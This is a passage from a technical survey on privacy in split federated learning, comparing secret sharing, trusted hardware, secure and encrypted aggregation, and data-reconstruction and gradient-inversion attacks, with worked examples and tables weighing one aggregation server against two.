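Secret sharing hides a number by splitting it into random-looking parts. Instead of encrypting the activations (3, 4, 2), the client can send random numbers (10, −6, 5) to one server and the remainder, (−7, 10, −3), to another. Each server applies the weights (1, 2, −1) to its share without learning the activations. Their results, −7 and 16, add up to the correct output, 9.

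This works because the layer only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. If the servers each applied a ReLU to their own result, they would get 0 and 16, which add up to 16 instead of 9. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) uses this kind of sharing and gets exact results only when the server's layers are linear. With the cut deep enough to leave only linear layers on the server, its network reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% for an unencrypted version with an earlier cut. One of the two servers still sees the labels and the network's outputs.

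Function secret sharing can handle a ReLU. As *Make Split, not Hijack* (2024) defines it, the method splits a function f into two parts, f₀ and f₁, so that

f₀(x) + f₁(x) = f(x)

for every input x, while neither part alone reveals f. The client adds a secret random mask to its activations and sends the masked values to both servers. The function they share removes the mask and applies the ReLU, so neither server learns the mask or the activations. Each server gets a random-looking share of the correct result.

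In *Split Happens*, Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2025) applied this to the U-shaped split. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers for ten epochs.

| Images | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, shared | Time, plain | Time, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 97.2% | 1.4 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 79.2% | 1.5 minutes | 362 minutes |
| CIFAR | 65.8% | 45.8% | 1.2 minutes | 570 minutes |

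Training traffic rose only two to four times, far less than with homomorphic encryption. Khan and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on CIFAR to its more complex images, but the images alone can't account for it. AriaNN, an older system that runs the whole network under function secret sharing, reached 65.6% accuracy on the same images, against 66.0% without protection, though it took about four times as long.

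With both kinds of sharing, the two servers can recover the activations exactly if they pool their information. A system that uses secret sharing therefore still needs a second independent party.

### Trusted hardware

The server's layers can also run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Clients encrypt their activations for the program inside, which decrypts them, trains on them and returns encrypted gradients. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program, so that clients can check which program it is before they send anything.

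The program computes on ordinary numbers, so it can use any type of layer and runs far faster than homomorphic encryption. But clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and its isolation of the program. That isolation has failed before. In 2018, for example, the Foreshadow attack extracted protected data from Intel's SGX, one of the best-known systems of this kind.

### Adding up sub-models without seeing them

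The fed server needs only the average of the clients' sub-models, but in plain SplitFed it receives each one separately. An individual update can reveal something about that client's data. Secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues developed for federated learning, hides the individual updates.

Suppose one weight has the values 5, 2 and 8 in the sub-models of clients 1, 2 and 3. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. The numbers are 40 for clients 1 and 2, −17 for clients 1 and 3, and 29 for clients 2 and 3.

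- Client 1 sends 5 + 40 − 17 = 28.
- Client 2 sends 2 − 40 + 29 = −9.
- Client 3 sends 8 + 17 − 29 = −4.

The server adds 28, −9 and −4 and gets 15, the same as 5 + 2 + 8, because each random number is added once and subtracted once. Dividing by three gives the average, 5. In practice, the clients draw the masks from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks like a random number. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its model weights by its number of examples before masking them.

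If a client disconnects after the others have sent their values, some masks do not cancel. Without client 3, the total would be 19 instead of 7. The full protocol lets the remaining clients help the server remove the leftover masks.

Secure aggregation protects a client only if enough other clients are honest. If clients 1 and 2 tell the server their values, the server can subtract them from the total of 15 to get client 3's. Batbaatar and Yoon also point out that secure aggregation does not protect activations, which clients in split learning send separately.

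### Averaging under encryption instead of using a fed server

Thapa and colleagues suggest that the edge server could do the fed server's job if it averaged the sub-models under homomorphic encryption. The clients would encrypt their sub-models with a key that the server lacks. The server would add them up and return the encrypted average for the clients to decrypt. Averaging needs only addition and one multiplication, so it takes far less computation than training on encrypted activations.

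Secure aggregation cannot replace a separate fed server because it would reveal the total of the clients' sub-models, and therefore their average, to the edge server. An edge server that knew the average could run the white-box attack on each client's next batch.

In *SplitML* (2025), a framework for federated training of partly shared networks, clients train their own networks on unencrypted data and encrypt only the first layers for averaging. Each client has its own secret key, so no single client can decrypt another's upload. But the server combines the clients' partial decryptions and can then read the average. This reveals less to the SplitML server, which receives no smashed data during training, than it would to an edge server, which would have both the weights and the activations. To keep the weights from an edge server, the clients would have to combine the partial decryptions themselves.

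In SplitML, encrypted averaging took only 1.2 to 1.5 seconds of a 25- to 30-second epoch. But the shared layers had only 64 weights in total, and the researchers simulated all three clients on one laptop, so the test did not include network delays. The networks reached higher accuracy in three epochs than separately trained networks did in six, but that gain came from sharing their first layers, not from encryption.

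Even if the server never sees the average, every client does and could pass it to the server. Encrypted averaging also leaves the smashed data readable, so passive attacks such as SDAR still work.

### When the averaging server cheats

Secure aggregation hides what clients send, but the server still chooses the model they start from. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) uses this to isolate one client's update. A malicious server sends the normal model to its target and altered models to everyone else. In the altered models, one layer's outputs are always negative, so the ReLU after it returns only zeros and the gradients become zero.

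In the example above, the server would give clients 1 and 2 weights that their training cannot change. It already knows what they will send back, so it can subtract that from the total and find client 3's values. The masks cancel correctly, and the attack works with any number of clients. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese conclude that secure aggregation in federated learning offers a "false sense of security".

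Clients could catch this attack by checking that they all received the same model. That check would not stop the attack in *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which the server sends every client the same altered model. The server first trains an encoder and a decoder on auxiliary images. It then sends out a model that contains the encoder, followed by linear layers designed so that their combined gradients reveal the encoder's output for individual images. The decoder turns those outputs back into images. The attack can recover hundreds of images from a single round of training, without changing the network's architecture.

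Both attacks target federated learning, where clients train the entire network. In split federated learning, the linear layers that Scale-MIA needs usually run on the edge server, so Scale-MIA would not carry over directly. The attack with different models could work on the clients' layers, but clients with altered layers might send the same smashed data for every image. An honest edge server could detect this, but the operator of a server that handled both aggregation and training would have no reason to report it.

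Encrypted averaging has a simpler weakness when the averaging server holds the public key, as it does in SplitML. A malicious server could use the key to encrypt a sub-model of its own and return it in place of the real average. It would then know the exact weights that every client uses for the next batch. None of these papers tests this attack, but it follows from how public-key encryption works. Clients could guard against it by checking the average, for example by repeating the addition on the encrypted uploads, though that would require each client to receive every upload.

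## Why are the aggregation and training servers given to different parties?

Someone has to average the clients' sub-models, and unless the clients encrypt them, that party can read the weights. In 2020, Thapa and colleagues gave this job to a second server so that the edge server would never receive the sub-models. Later researchers argue more specifically that a party with both the sub-models and the smashed data could reconstruct the clients' records. They are right, but Lin and colleagues, who state this most explicitly, support it with the wrong attack. Many designs use a single server anyway.

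### How the second server came about

In the relay form of split learning, the training server never has to read the clients' weights, because it only stores an encrypted file for the next client. Gupta and Raskar also described a version in which the server gives the next client the previous client's address and the two clients exchange the encrypted weights directly, so the server doesn't store them.

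Averaging is harder to hide, because nobody can add up files encrypted in the ordinary way. Thapa and colleagues therefore introduced the fed server, an extra server "at the client-side". They point out that averaging takes little computing power, so the fed server can run on a modest machine close to the clients. In the VGG-11 network from *ResSFL*, for example, the client's two convolutional layers have about 76,000 weights. Averaging these weights across 100 clients takes about 7.6 million multiply-and-add steps, while running the whole network on one image takes 153.7 million operations.

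They argued that the design protected privacy because the edge server would have to work out all of a client's weights before it could infer the data, which they thought "highly unlikely" with wide enough fully connected layers. Their experiments did not meet that condition, because they cut all four networks within the first four layers, before any fully connected layer. Attacks such as SDAR have since shown that the server doesn't need the exact weights.

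Separating the servers was also meant to protect the model. Thapa and colleagues assume that whoever runs each server may be curious about the full network as well as the data. With two servers, neither receives the whole network. This matters if a group of hospitals owns the model and rents the edge server from a cloud company.

Pasquini and colleagues stated the need for separation more firmly in 2021, writing that split federated learning requires an additional server because a single one would have access to both parts of the network, "violating the security of the protocol". However, the rest of their paper shows that hiding the client's layers from the server, which they call "security through obscurity", does not make the data safe.

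### What supports the claim in HASFL

Lin and colleagues write that the fed and edge servers "usually belong to separate parties" because a malicious server in both roles could potentially reconstruct users' data. They cite only Pasquini and colleagues' paper for this.

The main attack in that paper is feature-space hijacking, which an edge server can carry out without the client sub-models, so a reader who followed the citation could reasonably conclude that separate servers are pointless. The paper's only direct support for Lin and colleagues is a remark, not tested experimentally, that a single server violates the protocol's security.

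The white-box attacks are much better evidence, especially the one by Li and colleagues, who tested the exact situation that Lin and colleagues describe. These attacks also make the case for separation stronger than Lin and colleagues suggest, because a server with both sets of information can reconstruct the data without being malicious.

The word "usually" is a separate claim about who operates these systems, and Pasquini and colleagues' paper has no survey of operators to support it.

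### Why many designs use one server

Some researchers have kept the two servers. *Wireless large AI model* (2025), a survey of AI in mobile networks, describes a fed server that distributes and averages the clients' layers and a main server that trains the rest. *Edge-assisted U-Shaped Split Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving for Internet of Things* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses three tiers: devices, edge servers that run the middle layers for nearby devices, and a central server. The network's layout is a major reason for this division. Edge nodes can be gateways, routers or mobile base stations, which are close to the devices and have more computing power than they do.

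Others leave out the fed server. Mu and Shen (2023), in *Communication and Storage Efficient Federated Split Learning*, describe the standard SplitFed workflow as having a single server that trains on the smashed data and averages the clients' layers. Their convergence proof assumes averaging after every batch. In that setting, the server would have the exact client weights that produced every batch of smashed data, instead of only the first batch of each round.

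In the 2025 version of their work, Mu and Shen justify using a single server by its simplicity and reserve separate servers for cases "when privacy is of concern". But they also present federated learning as a response to privacy concerns, so privacy is probably a concern in most of the settings they have in mind.

A single server is especially convenient when the cut moves during training. *DynSL* (Radovič, Akkus and colleagues, 2026) shifts layers between clients and server to keep slow devices from holding up the others. Each client starts an epoch with its minimum number of layers. The server sends it more layers as it gauges the client's speed, and takes some back if the client slows down. At the end of the epoch, the server averages the copies of each layer, weighted by the number of examples each copy has processed since it separated from the shared version. On 24 small devices of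 six types, this reduced the time per epoch by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method.

For privacy, DynSL relies on each client setting a minimum number of layers that it will run, on the grounds that deeper layers produce activations that are harder to invert. Radovič and colleagues cite Pasquini and colleagues' paper, among other works, for this. In that paper, though, a deeper cut slowed the hijacking attack but barely changed the final error.

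The schedule also works against the clients. At the start of an epoch, every client has the minimum number of layers and the exact weights the server has just sent, so the batch the server can match exactly also comes from the shallowest cut the client allows. This conclusion comes from the protocol rather than the experiments, which measured training time and accuracy.

DynSL could probably still use two servers. The layers below the lowest minimum never run on the training server, so a separate fed server could average them while the training server averages the rest. The training server would then lack the first layers of every client's sub-model, which it needs for a white-box attack.

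Jin and colleagues use one server for a different reason. They want it to end up with a complete model that it can deploy, as in ordinary federated learning. Withholding the clients' layers would only delay data reconstruction, because the server has to receive them eventually. If it kept the smashed data from the last few batches, the final sub-model would be close to the weights that produced that data. Jin and colleagues therefore rely on the clients' secret adapters.

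Whether to separate the servers depends partly on who will own the finished model. If the clients own it and only rent computing power, the edge server never needs their layers, and using a separate fed server has little downside. If the operator of the edge server owns it, separation protects the data only as long as the operator doesn't have both the finished model and old smashed data.

| Design | Who averages the client sub-models | What limits a curious averaging server |
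|---|---|---|
| SplitFed, Thapa and colleagues | Separate fed server | It receives no smashed data |
| HASFL, Lin and colleagues | Separate fed server | It receives no smashed data |
| CSE-FSL, Mu and Shen | Training server | Nothing, unless the operators separate the roles |
| DynSL, Radovič and colleagues | Training server | A minimum number of layers on each client |
| PrivPair, Jin and colleagues | Training server | Secret adapters on the clients |

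### Who runs the servers in practice

The experiments provide little information about who would operate these servers. Thapa and colleagues ran the fed server and the main server on two nodes of the same computing cluster and put the clients on other nodes. Lin and colleagues did all their training on one workstation, which simulated 20 devices and both servers. The simulated connection between the servers ran at 360 to 380 megabits per second by default. Radovič and colleagues used real devices, but in a research testbed with one server.

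Setups like these can measure speed and accuracy without a second organisation, so the claim that separate parties usually run the two servers rests on papers and simulations. Pasquini and colleagues reported in 2021 that commercial and open-source software used split learning and that several start-ups relied on it. But their report covered split learning in general, and its relay form doesn't need a fed server.

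Thapa and colleagues also describe how trust might work in healthcare. Hospitals would admit only platforms and researchers they already trusted, and would leave if a platform turned out to have malicious servers or clients. This could protect against tampering that a hospital can detect, but not against a curious server.

Designs based on secret sharing also depend on independent servers. *Make Split, not Hijack* assumes that its two servers are "hosted independently" and calls this realistic because other work on two-party computation assumes the same. That shows the assumption is common, but not that anyone has met it.

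### A working example from telemetry

Companies that collect usage statistics from phones and browsers have a similar problem. They want totals, such as how many devices have a setting switched on, but not each person's answer. Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh published in 2017, solves this with two servers and secret sharing.

Suppose three devices have the values 1, 0 and 1. The first sends 7 to one server and −6 to the other, the second sends −3 and 3, and the third sends 12 and −11. The first server's numbers add up to 16 and the second's to −14. The two totals add up to 2, the correct count, and neither server has learned any device's value.

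A dishonest device could spoil the total by sending shares of a million instead of 0 or 1. Each device therefore attaches a zero-knowledge proof that lets the servers check that the hidden value is valid without seeing it. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) extends the protection to data still on the device. The device stores its sensitive records as shares, each encrypted with a different server's public key. Someone who repeatedly breaks into the device still can't read the records without help from one of the servers.

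During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used a system of this kind, based on Prio, to collect statistics from phones' exposure notifications. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, ran one server and the US National Cancer Institute ran the other. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has since drafted the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. It defines the messages between the devices and two aggregators, so that different organisations can run compatible servers.

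The precedent shows that two organisations can share this kind of work, but the protection is stronger in telemetry than in split federated learning, because a single Prio server holds only random-looking numbers, while an edge server holds smashed data that it can attack on its own.

Clients could use Prio's method to average their sub-models without a fed server. Each client would split its sub-model into two shares and send one to each of two aggregators. The aggregators would add up their shares and return the totals to the clients, which would combine them to get the average. Neither aggregator would see an individual sub-model or the average, so the edge server's operator could run one of them, but an independent organisation would have to run the other.

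### What separate parties would have to do

Two servers count as separate only if no single administrator can access both. Two machines in the same company's cloud account would not qualify. If two companies rented machines from the same cloud provider, they would keep their data from each other but would still have to trust the provider.

*Deduplication-while-Training* (2026), which describes a federated learning system that removes duplicate records across clients, is more specific than most papers about who should run each server. A public cloud provider averages the models, and an independent security organisation runs a second server that handles cryptographic keys. The paper says this arrangement effectively avoids the risk of collusion. Separating the roles this way makes collusion harder, since both organisations would have to agree to it, but doesn't rule it out.

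In split federated learning, the cloud provider would be the natural choice to run the edge server, which needs the most computing power. The clients could run the fed server themselves. Hospitals, for example, could do this through an association, which would have more reason to protect the data than a second commercial provider that might have no stake in it. The association would still see each hospital's own sub-model unless the hospitals used secure aggregation.

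If the edge server is at a base station or gateway, the clients' uploads to the fed server may pass through it. Thapa and colleagues assume that all communication is encrypted, but for separation to work, only the fed server should be able to decrypt the clients' sub-models, and only the clients should be able to decrypt the average it returns. Otherwise, the edge server could collect the weights as they pass through.

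Both operators should also delete data they no longer need. A white-box attack works just as well on old records, so an edge server that had kept its smashed data for years could use it as soon as it obtained the matching sub-models. A merger, court order or data breach could bring the two sets together without either operator planning it. Prompt deletion would not interfere with training, because the fed server needs each client's sub-model only until it has computed the average, and in SplitFed the edge server needs each batch of smashed data only until it has returned the gradient. Operators often keep backups and logs for other reasons, and the same rule would have to cover those.

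Contracts and regulation can discourage collusion. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) assumes that the server does not collude with clients, because large organisations tend to run such servers and regulators watch them much more closely than individual, possibly anonymous clients. In the paper's analysis, if the server does collude, a baseline system that relies only on differential privacy keeps the same guarantee, and the colluding parties learn only which clients took part in each round.

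Plain SplitFed has no such fallback, because no noise or encryption limits what the two operators can reconstruct if they pool their records. Clients could not detect the pooling from the training, so a contract would need to let them, or an auditor they choose, inspect both operators' access records and check that both delete the data on time.

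## How much protection does separating the servers give?

Having a separate fed server do the aggregation keeps the client sub-models away from the edge server, but the edge server still receives the smashed data. The separation therefore protects training data only to the extent that reconstructing it from smashed data is harder without the client weights. Not having the weights made a large difference in 2019, but the difference has shrunk since. The edge server can also get the weights, or something close to them, in several ways without the fed server's help.

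### What the weights are worth to an attacker

He and colleagues measured the difference by attacking the same trained networks with different kinds of access. All three attackers in the table end by running the same gradient descent on a guessed image. One uses the client's real layers. Another can run chosen images through those layers and uses the results to build a stand-in for them. The third attacker has neither kind of access and trains its stand-in against the server's layers. It knows the layer structure and has the clients' own training images, which is more than a real server should have. The scores are PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

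| Data and position of the cut | Has the weights | Can run chosen images through the client's layers | Has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 39.7 / 0.997 | 39.7 / 0.997 | 17.6 / 0.742 |
| MNIST, second | 15.1 / 0.600 | 15.4 / 0.610 | 9.6 / 0.498 |
| CIFAR-10, first | 37.6 / 0.996 | 28.7 / 0.977 | 21.2 / 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth | 19.5 / 0.694 | 18.0 / 0.689 | 12.7 / 0.175 |
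| CIFAR-10, sixth | 13.4 / 0.163 | 12.6 / 0.115 | 11.1 / 0.042 |

On CIFAR-10, access to the weights determined whether an attacker could recover recognisable images only at the middle cut, after the fourth layer. With the cut after the first layer, every attacker recovered recognisable images, and with the cut after the sixth, none did. At the middle cut, the attacker with the weights reached an SSIM of 0.694. The attacker without any access reached 0.175, below the 0.3 threshold for a recognisable image, and its squared error was nearly five times as high.

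Running chosen images through the client's layers was almost as useful as having the weights, so an edge server that could do this would gain little from also having the sub-model.

Erdoğan and colleagues repeated the comparison with UnSplit, which estimates the image and the weights together. They gave the attackers no auxiliary images. Averaged over six cuts, the white-box attack had the highest PSNR, followed by UnSplit and then the query-free attack. But He and colleagues designed the query-free attack for a server with labelled images, so this ranking may not hold for a server that can collect some.

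Erdoğan and colleagues also counted how many chosen images an attacker would have to run through the client's layers to match UnSplit. With one client layer, the attacker needed 12 images on MNIST, 17 on Fashion-MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10. With four client layers, the attacker needed between 70 and 76. A few dozen queries were therefore enough to match what UnSplit could infer from the smashed data and the architecture.

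Knowing the weights also helps an attacker get past a defence. When Erdoğan and colleagues trained clients with the distance-correlation penalty, only the query-free reconstructions became much worse. UnSplit's error rose from 0.065 to 0.078 on MNIST and from 0.177 to 0.181 on Fashion-MNIST, and its copy of the client's layers was as accurate as the original. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the architecture or the weights can undo much of the penalty's effect.

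### How much of the gap is left

SDAR, which trains a stand-in for the client's layers and a decoder alongside the real network, does far better without the weights than the 2019 attack. On CIFAR-10, with 11 of ResNet-20's layers on the client, Zhu and colleagues reported a reconstruction error of 0.0118, or about 19.3 decibels. The 2019 white-box attack, which had the weights, reached 19.5 decibels through only four layers.

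That comparison favors SDAR in some ways. SDAR had as many images as the client, from the same dataset, while the 2019 white-box attack used none. ResNet-20 also has shortcuts that carry information around its layers, which may make it easier to invert. White-box attacks have improved since then, for example by searching with generative models. Zhu and colleagues didn't run a white-box attack on their own networks, so they didn't measure the remaining gap between SDAR and white-box attacks.

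The plots for PCAT and SDAR give indirect evidence of how much protection separation provides. The server has full access to its stand-in for the client's model, so the decoder's error on the server's own images is roughly what a white-box decoder would achieve. PCAT's decoder did well on those images but much worse on the client's, while SDAR's also worked well on the client's. SDAR's reconstructions were nearly as good as the hijacking attack's.

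Against SDAR, the distance-correlation penalty had a moderate effect. Zhu and colleagues let the server add the same penalty to its stand-in. On CIFAR-100, with 15 layers on the client, a penalty weight of 0.4 raised the reconstruction error from 0.022 to 0.041 and lowered training accuracy from 96.3% to 94.3%. Doubling the weight barely raised the error further, but training accuracy fell to 74.6%. The reconstructed pictures were still recognisable, and Zhu and colleagues judge the defence impractical because larger weights reduce accuracy too much. The 0.4 setting looks less impractical than they suggest, although they don't report accuracy on new images.

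An attacker who has the client model's weights can reconstruct private images by gradient descent without any other images. SDAR and FORA work without the weights, but they need images similar to the private ones. Separating the servers therefore protects unusual records best and does little for photographs of faces or common objects, because anyone can download similar photographs.

### How the edge server can get the sub-model anyway

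The most direct way around the separation is for the training server to collude with the fed server, which Thapa and colleagues assume does not happen. Two servers that pool their records hold exactly what a single server would, so results for a single server also apply to them. In the attack Li and colleagues tested in *ResSFL*, a single server reconstructed images with an error of only 0.005.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* also tested SplitFed, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 images, with a single server that received both the smashed data and the clients' updated weights. The attack recovered the images completely. Adding noise to the smashed data stopped the attack only at a privacy budget of 0.1, which reduced accuracy from 51% to 39%. The researchers didn't attack the smashed data alone, so their result doesn't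 show how much the updates contributed.

Collusion would take little effort, since the client layers in *ResSFL* take up only about 0.3 MB at the usual precision. To keep the edge server's copy exact, the fed server would have to send a new one after each averaging. But a single copy from late in training might be enough for a good decoder, since the weights usually change more slowly by then.

A client can supply the same file. Pham, Phan and colleagues tested this in the relay form of split learning in *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing to Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (2022). One client took part normally and trained a decoder using its own data and the weights that clients share. It then applied the decoder to another client's smashed data, which it could get from the server or by eavesdropping. The server could also mount the attack by asking the colluding client to process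 chosen images. Pham and colleagues note that SplitFed is vulnerable to the same attack because averaging gives every client identical weights.

A colluding client is more useful to an attacker than a colluding fed server in one respect, because it has real records of its own for training the decoder. The risk of collusion also grows with the number of clients. If each client had an independent 1% chance of colluding, the chance of at least one colluder would be about 5% with five hospitals and 63% with 100 phones. If anyone can join, the edge server's operator could enrol a client of its own. Separate servers therefore protect a small group of vetted institutions much better than they protect an open system.

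In HASFL, the edge server initialises the whole model, so it has a copy of the starting weights without any collusion. Lin and colleagues simulated 20 devices. If each device's first batch had 16 images, the edge server would know the exact weights used to process 320 private images. UnSplit worked almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, so random starting weights are unlikely to protect these images.

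The edge server might be able to keep its copy of a client's layers current by recovering each batch and repeating the client's update, as a single server could between averagings. If it did this for every client, it could also compute the average that the fed server was about to send. But its errors would accumulate because it would have no uploaded weights to correct them with. This attack is inferred from the protocol, and no experiment shows how long the copy would remain useful. Clients could prevent it by having the fed server choose the starting weights for their layers.

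The edge server learns more when clients can cut the model at different depths. Suppose client A runs two layers, client B four and client C six. The edge server runs layers 3 to 6 for A. In HASFL, the fed server averages these with B's and C's copies of the same layers and returns the result to the edge server. Right after each averaging, the edge server has the exact weights of layers 3 to 6 for every client and lacks only layers 1 and 2.

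To attack C, the edge server could search for the layer 2 activations that would produce C's smashed data, then treat them as if C had cut the network after layer 2. C runs six layers but gets less protection than six unknown layers would give, although its extra layers still discard some information. HASFL also reconsiders the cuts every few rounds, so the only layers that stay hidden are those the edge server has never run for any client. This attack, too, is inferred from the protocol and untested.

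When clients fine-tune a published model, the edge server has a close copy of their model from the start. Chen and colleagues' BiSR attack recovered most of the training text using only the published weights. Jin and colleagues argue that withholding the fine-tuned weights doesn't prevent this, because the server can still predict the labels accurately from its own copy.

The remaining route is to clone the client's layers from the smashed data, as UnSplit, PCAT, FORA and SDAR do. The studies behind these attacks didn't test clients whose layers drift apart between averagings.

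### Not sharing the client layers at all

In the version of split learning that Pham and colleagues call P-SL, clients never share their layers, so neither a fed server nor another client can leak them. Each client trains its own first layers with the common server, and no fed server is needed. After training, each client uses its private layers together with the server's shared layers.

P-SL reduced the leakage to a colluding party, measured by SSIM, by up to 50% compared with ordinary split learning. This reduction is a useful measure of how much identical client weights add to the leakage. The remaining leakage suggests that a colluding client's layers still help an attacker even when they differ from the victim's. One likely reason is that all the clients train against the same server layers, which pushes them towards similar activations.

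Accuracy was comparable to that of split learning when clients had similar mixtures of classes, even when some had much more data than others. Pham and colleagues concentrated on those cases because split learning does poorly when clients' data differ in kind. Training with clients that join late can also erase what the shared layers learned from earlier clients, and the server has to use a cache to prevent this.

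In *Privacy and Efficiency of Communications in Federated Split Learning*, Zhang, Pinto and colleagues (2023) pair each client with its own edge server. A separate parameter server averages the edge servers' layers, while the clients keep theirs. The parameter server therefore never receives the client weights needed to invert the activations, and each edge server receives activations from only one client.

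Zhang and colleagues say separating the servers avoids model inversion attacks that rely on complete weights. It doesn't stop attacks on the activations, and their threat model includes an attacker who intercepts the activations, knows the client's architecture and has similar data to train a decoder. In their design, the client and edge server don't encrypt their traffic after the initial pairing, so someone other than a server could intercept it. Encrypting the connection would prevent this, but the edge server would still be in the same position as in SplitFed.

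The masking paper keeps a single server but makes the client's function less predictable. The client's weights stay at their starting values, and training learns a probability of keeping each one. For every batch, the client uses these probabilities to draw a random mask that switches off some of the weights. The server knows the starting weights and the average probabilities but not the mask behind a particular batch. Clients upload one random bit per weight instead of the probability. The researchers say this also reduces the risk when a client has only one example.

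### What the fed server can work out alone

The fed server receives no smashed data, but each client's update depends on that client's records. Recovering records from updates is known as gradient inversion. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) divides these attacks into analytical attacks, which calculate the input directly from the update, and optimisation-based attacks, which adjust a guessed input until it would produce nearly the same update.

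The simplest analytical attack works on a dense first layer, in which every output depends on every input. Suppose the layer adds a constant b, called the bias, to each output:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to a. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

For the private input (3, 1) and δ = 0.5, the weight gradients are (1.5, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the private input.

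The fed server receives weights instead of gradients, but this makes no difference after a single step. With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.15, −0.05) and the bias by −0.05, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change again gives (3, 1). The fed server needs neither the loss nor the later layers, because δ cancels in the division.

When a batch holds several records, the gradients mix their inputs. Suppose the second record in the batch is (2, 5), with δ = 0.3. The weight gradients add up to (2.1, 2.0) and the bias gradients to 0.8, so the division gives about (2.6, 2.5), a weighted average of the two records. If the second δ were −0.3, the result would be (4.5, −5), which resembles neither record. Further local steps add more records to the same sums, and δ changes as the weights do. If a client uploads after 50 batches of 100, each ratio combines up to 5,000 records.

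The division still recovers a record exactly if a ReLU follows the layer and that record is the only one in the batch that makes a particular output positive. The other records then contribute nothing to that output's gradients.

Most image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which makes the division much less useful. A filter applies the same weights to every small patch of the image, so the ratio gives a weighted average of the patches, even for a single image. The fed server would have to use an optimisation-based attack instead.

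These attacks normally need the whole network, because the attacker has to compute the update that a guessed image would cause. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested one on a simulated group of hospitals that trained a classifier on chest X-rays. Eight hospitals had 8 to 512 images each and used batches of four or eight, and a ninth had a single image. Each hospital made one training pass over its data before sending an update.

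The attack started from an average X-ray and adjusted it to match the client's update and its batch normalisation statistics. Only the client with one image leaked more than the starting image already showed, and the researchers could match that reconstruction to the exact original among all the clients' images. Larger batches and more local steps both made the attack less effective. It failed completely when the attacker lacked the model's current weights, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues say hiding only the most important layers can be enough to defeat it. In split federated learning, the fed server lacks every layer after the cut.

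In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) found that larger batches give less protection than this. They recovered recognisable photographs from clients that used batches of 16 and five local epochs. Their attack searches for a small version of each image, which reduces the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072, and then sharpens it with a network trained on public photographs. The attack still worked when clients sent only the sign of each number in the update.

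Yue and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their networks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their attacker knew the full model and was assumed to know every label. The sharpening network was trained on photographs from the same collection as the private ones, which helped it fill in plausible detail. A fed server would have neither the labels nor the later layers, so these results don't carry over directly.

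Counting unknowns gives a rough idea of how much harder the fed server's task is. Without the later layers, the server would have to guess the gradient at the cut as well as the image. In the VGG-11 network from *ResSFL*, each image has 3,072 pixel values and 8,192 gradient values, or 11,264 unknowns, and the update contains about 76,000 numbers. One image in one step might therefore be recoverable, but seven or more images would have more unknowns than the update has numbers. Knowing what images usually look like would help the server, as it helps attackers against compressed activations. Neither group of researchers attacked clients that run only the first few layers, so this estimate is untested.

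Besides reconstructing data, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports that recent versions of this attack combine gradients from several rounds, but it still considers split learning's activations the more direct reconstruction risk. Clients can also use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the fed server.

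### One server compared with two

Separation also limits the damage from a break-in. If one server does both jobs, an intruder who copies its records gets both the weights and the activations. With two servers, the intruder has to break into both or use one of the slower routes. The table compares the two arrangements for each kind of attacker, assuming unencrypted smashed data and no other defence.

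| Attacker | One server does both jobs | Two separate servers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious edge server, client layers trained from scratch | White-box attack, with near-exact images at early cuts | Recognisable images if it has similar data | Tested, but on different networks |
| Curious edge server, published starting weights | Most of the text | Most of the text | Tested with the published weights alone |
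| Curious fed server | Same party as the edge server | Updates only, with the greatest risk to clients that have very few records | Tested in federated learning, not in split federated learning |
| Edge and fed servers colluding | Same party | Same as one server | Follows from the protocol |
| Edge server and one client colluding | Extra data, but no new weights | Exact weights after each averaging | Tested in split learning by Pham and colleagues |
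| Malicious edge server | Steers the client's layers and recovers the images | Same as one server | Tested in split learning by Pasquini and colleagues |
| Intruder who copies one server's records | Weights and activations | Weights or activations, but not both | Follows from the protocol |
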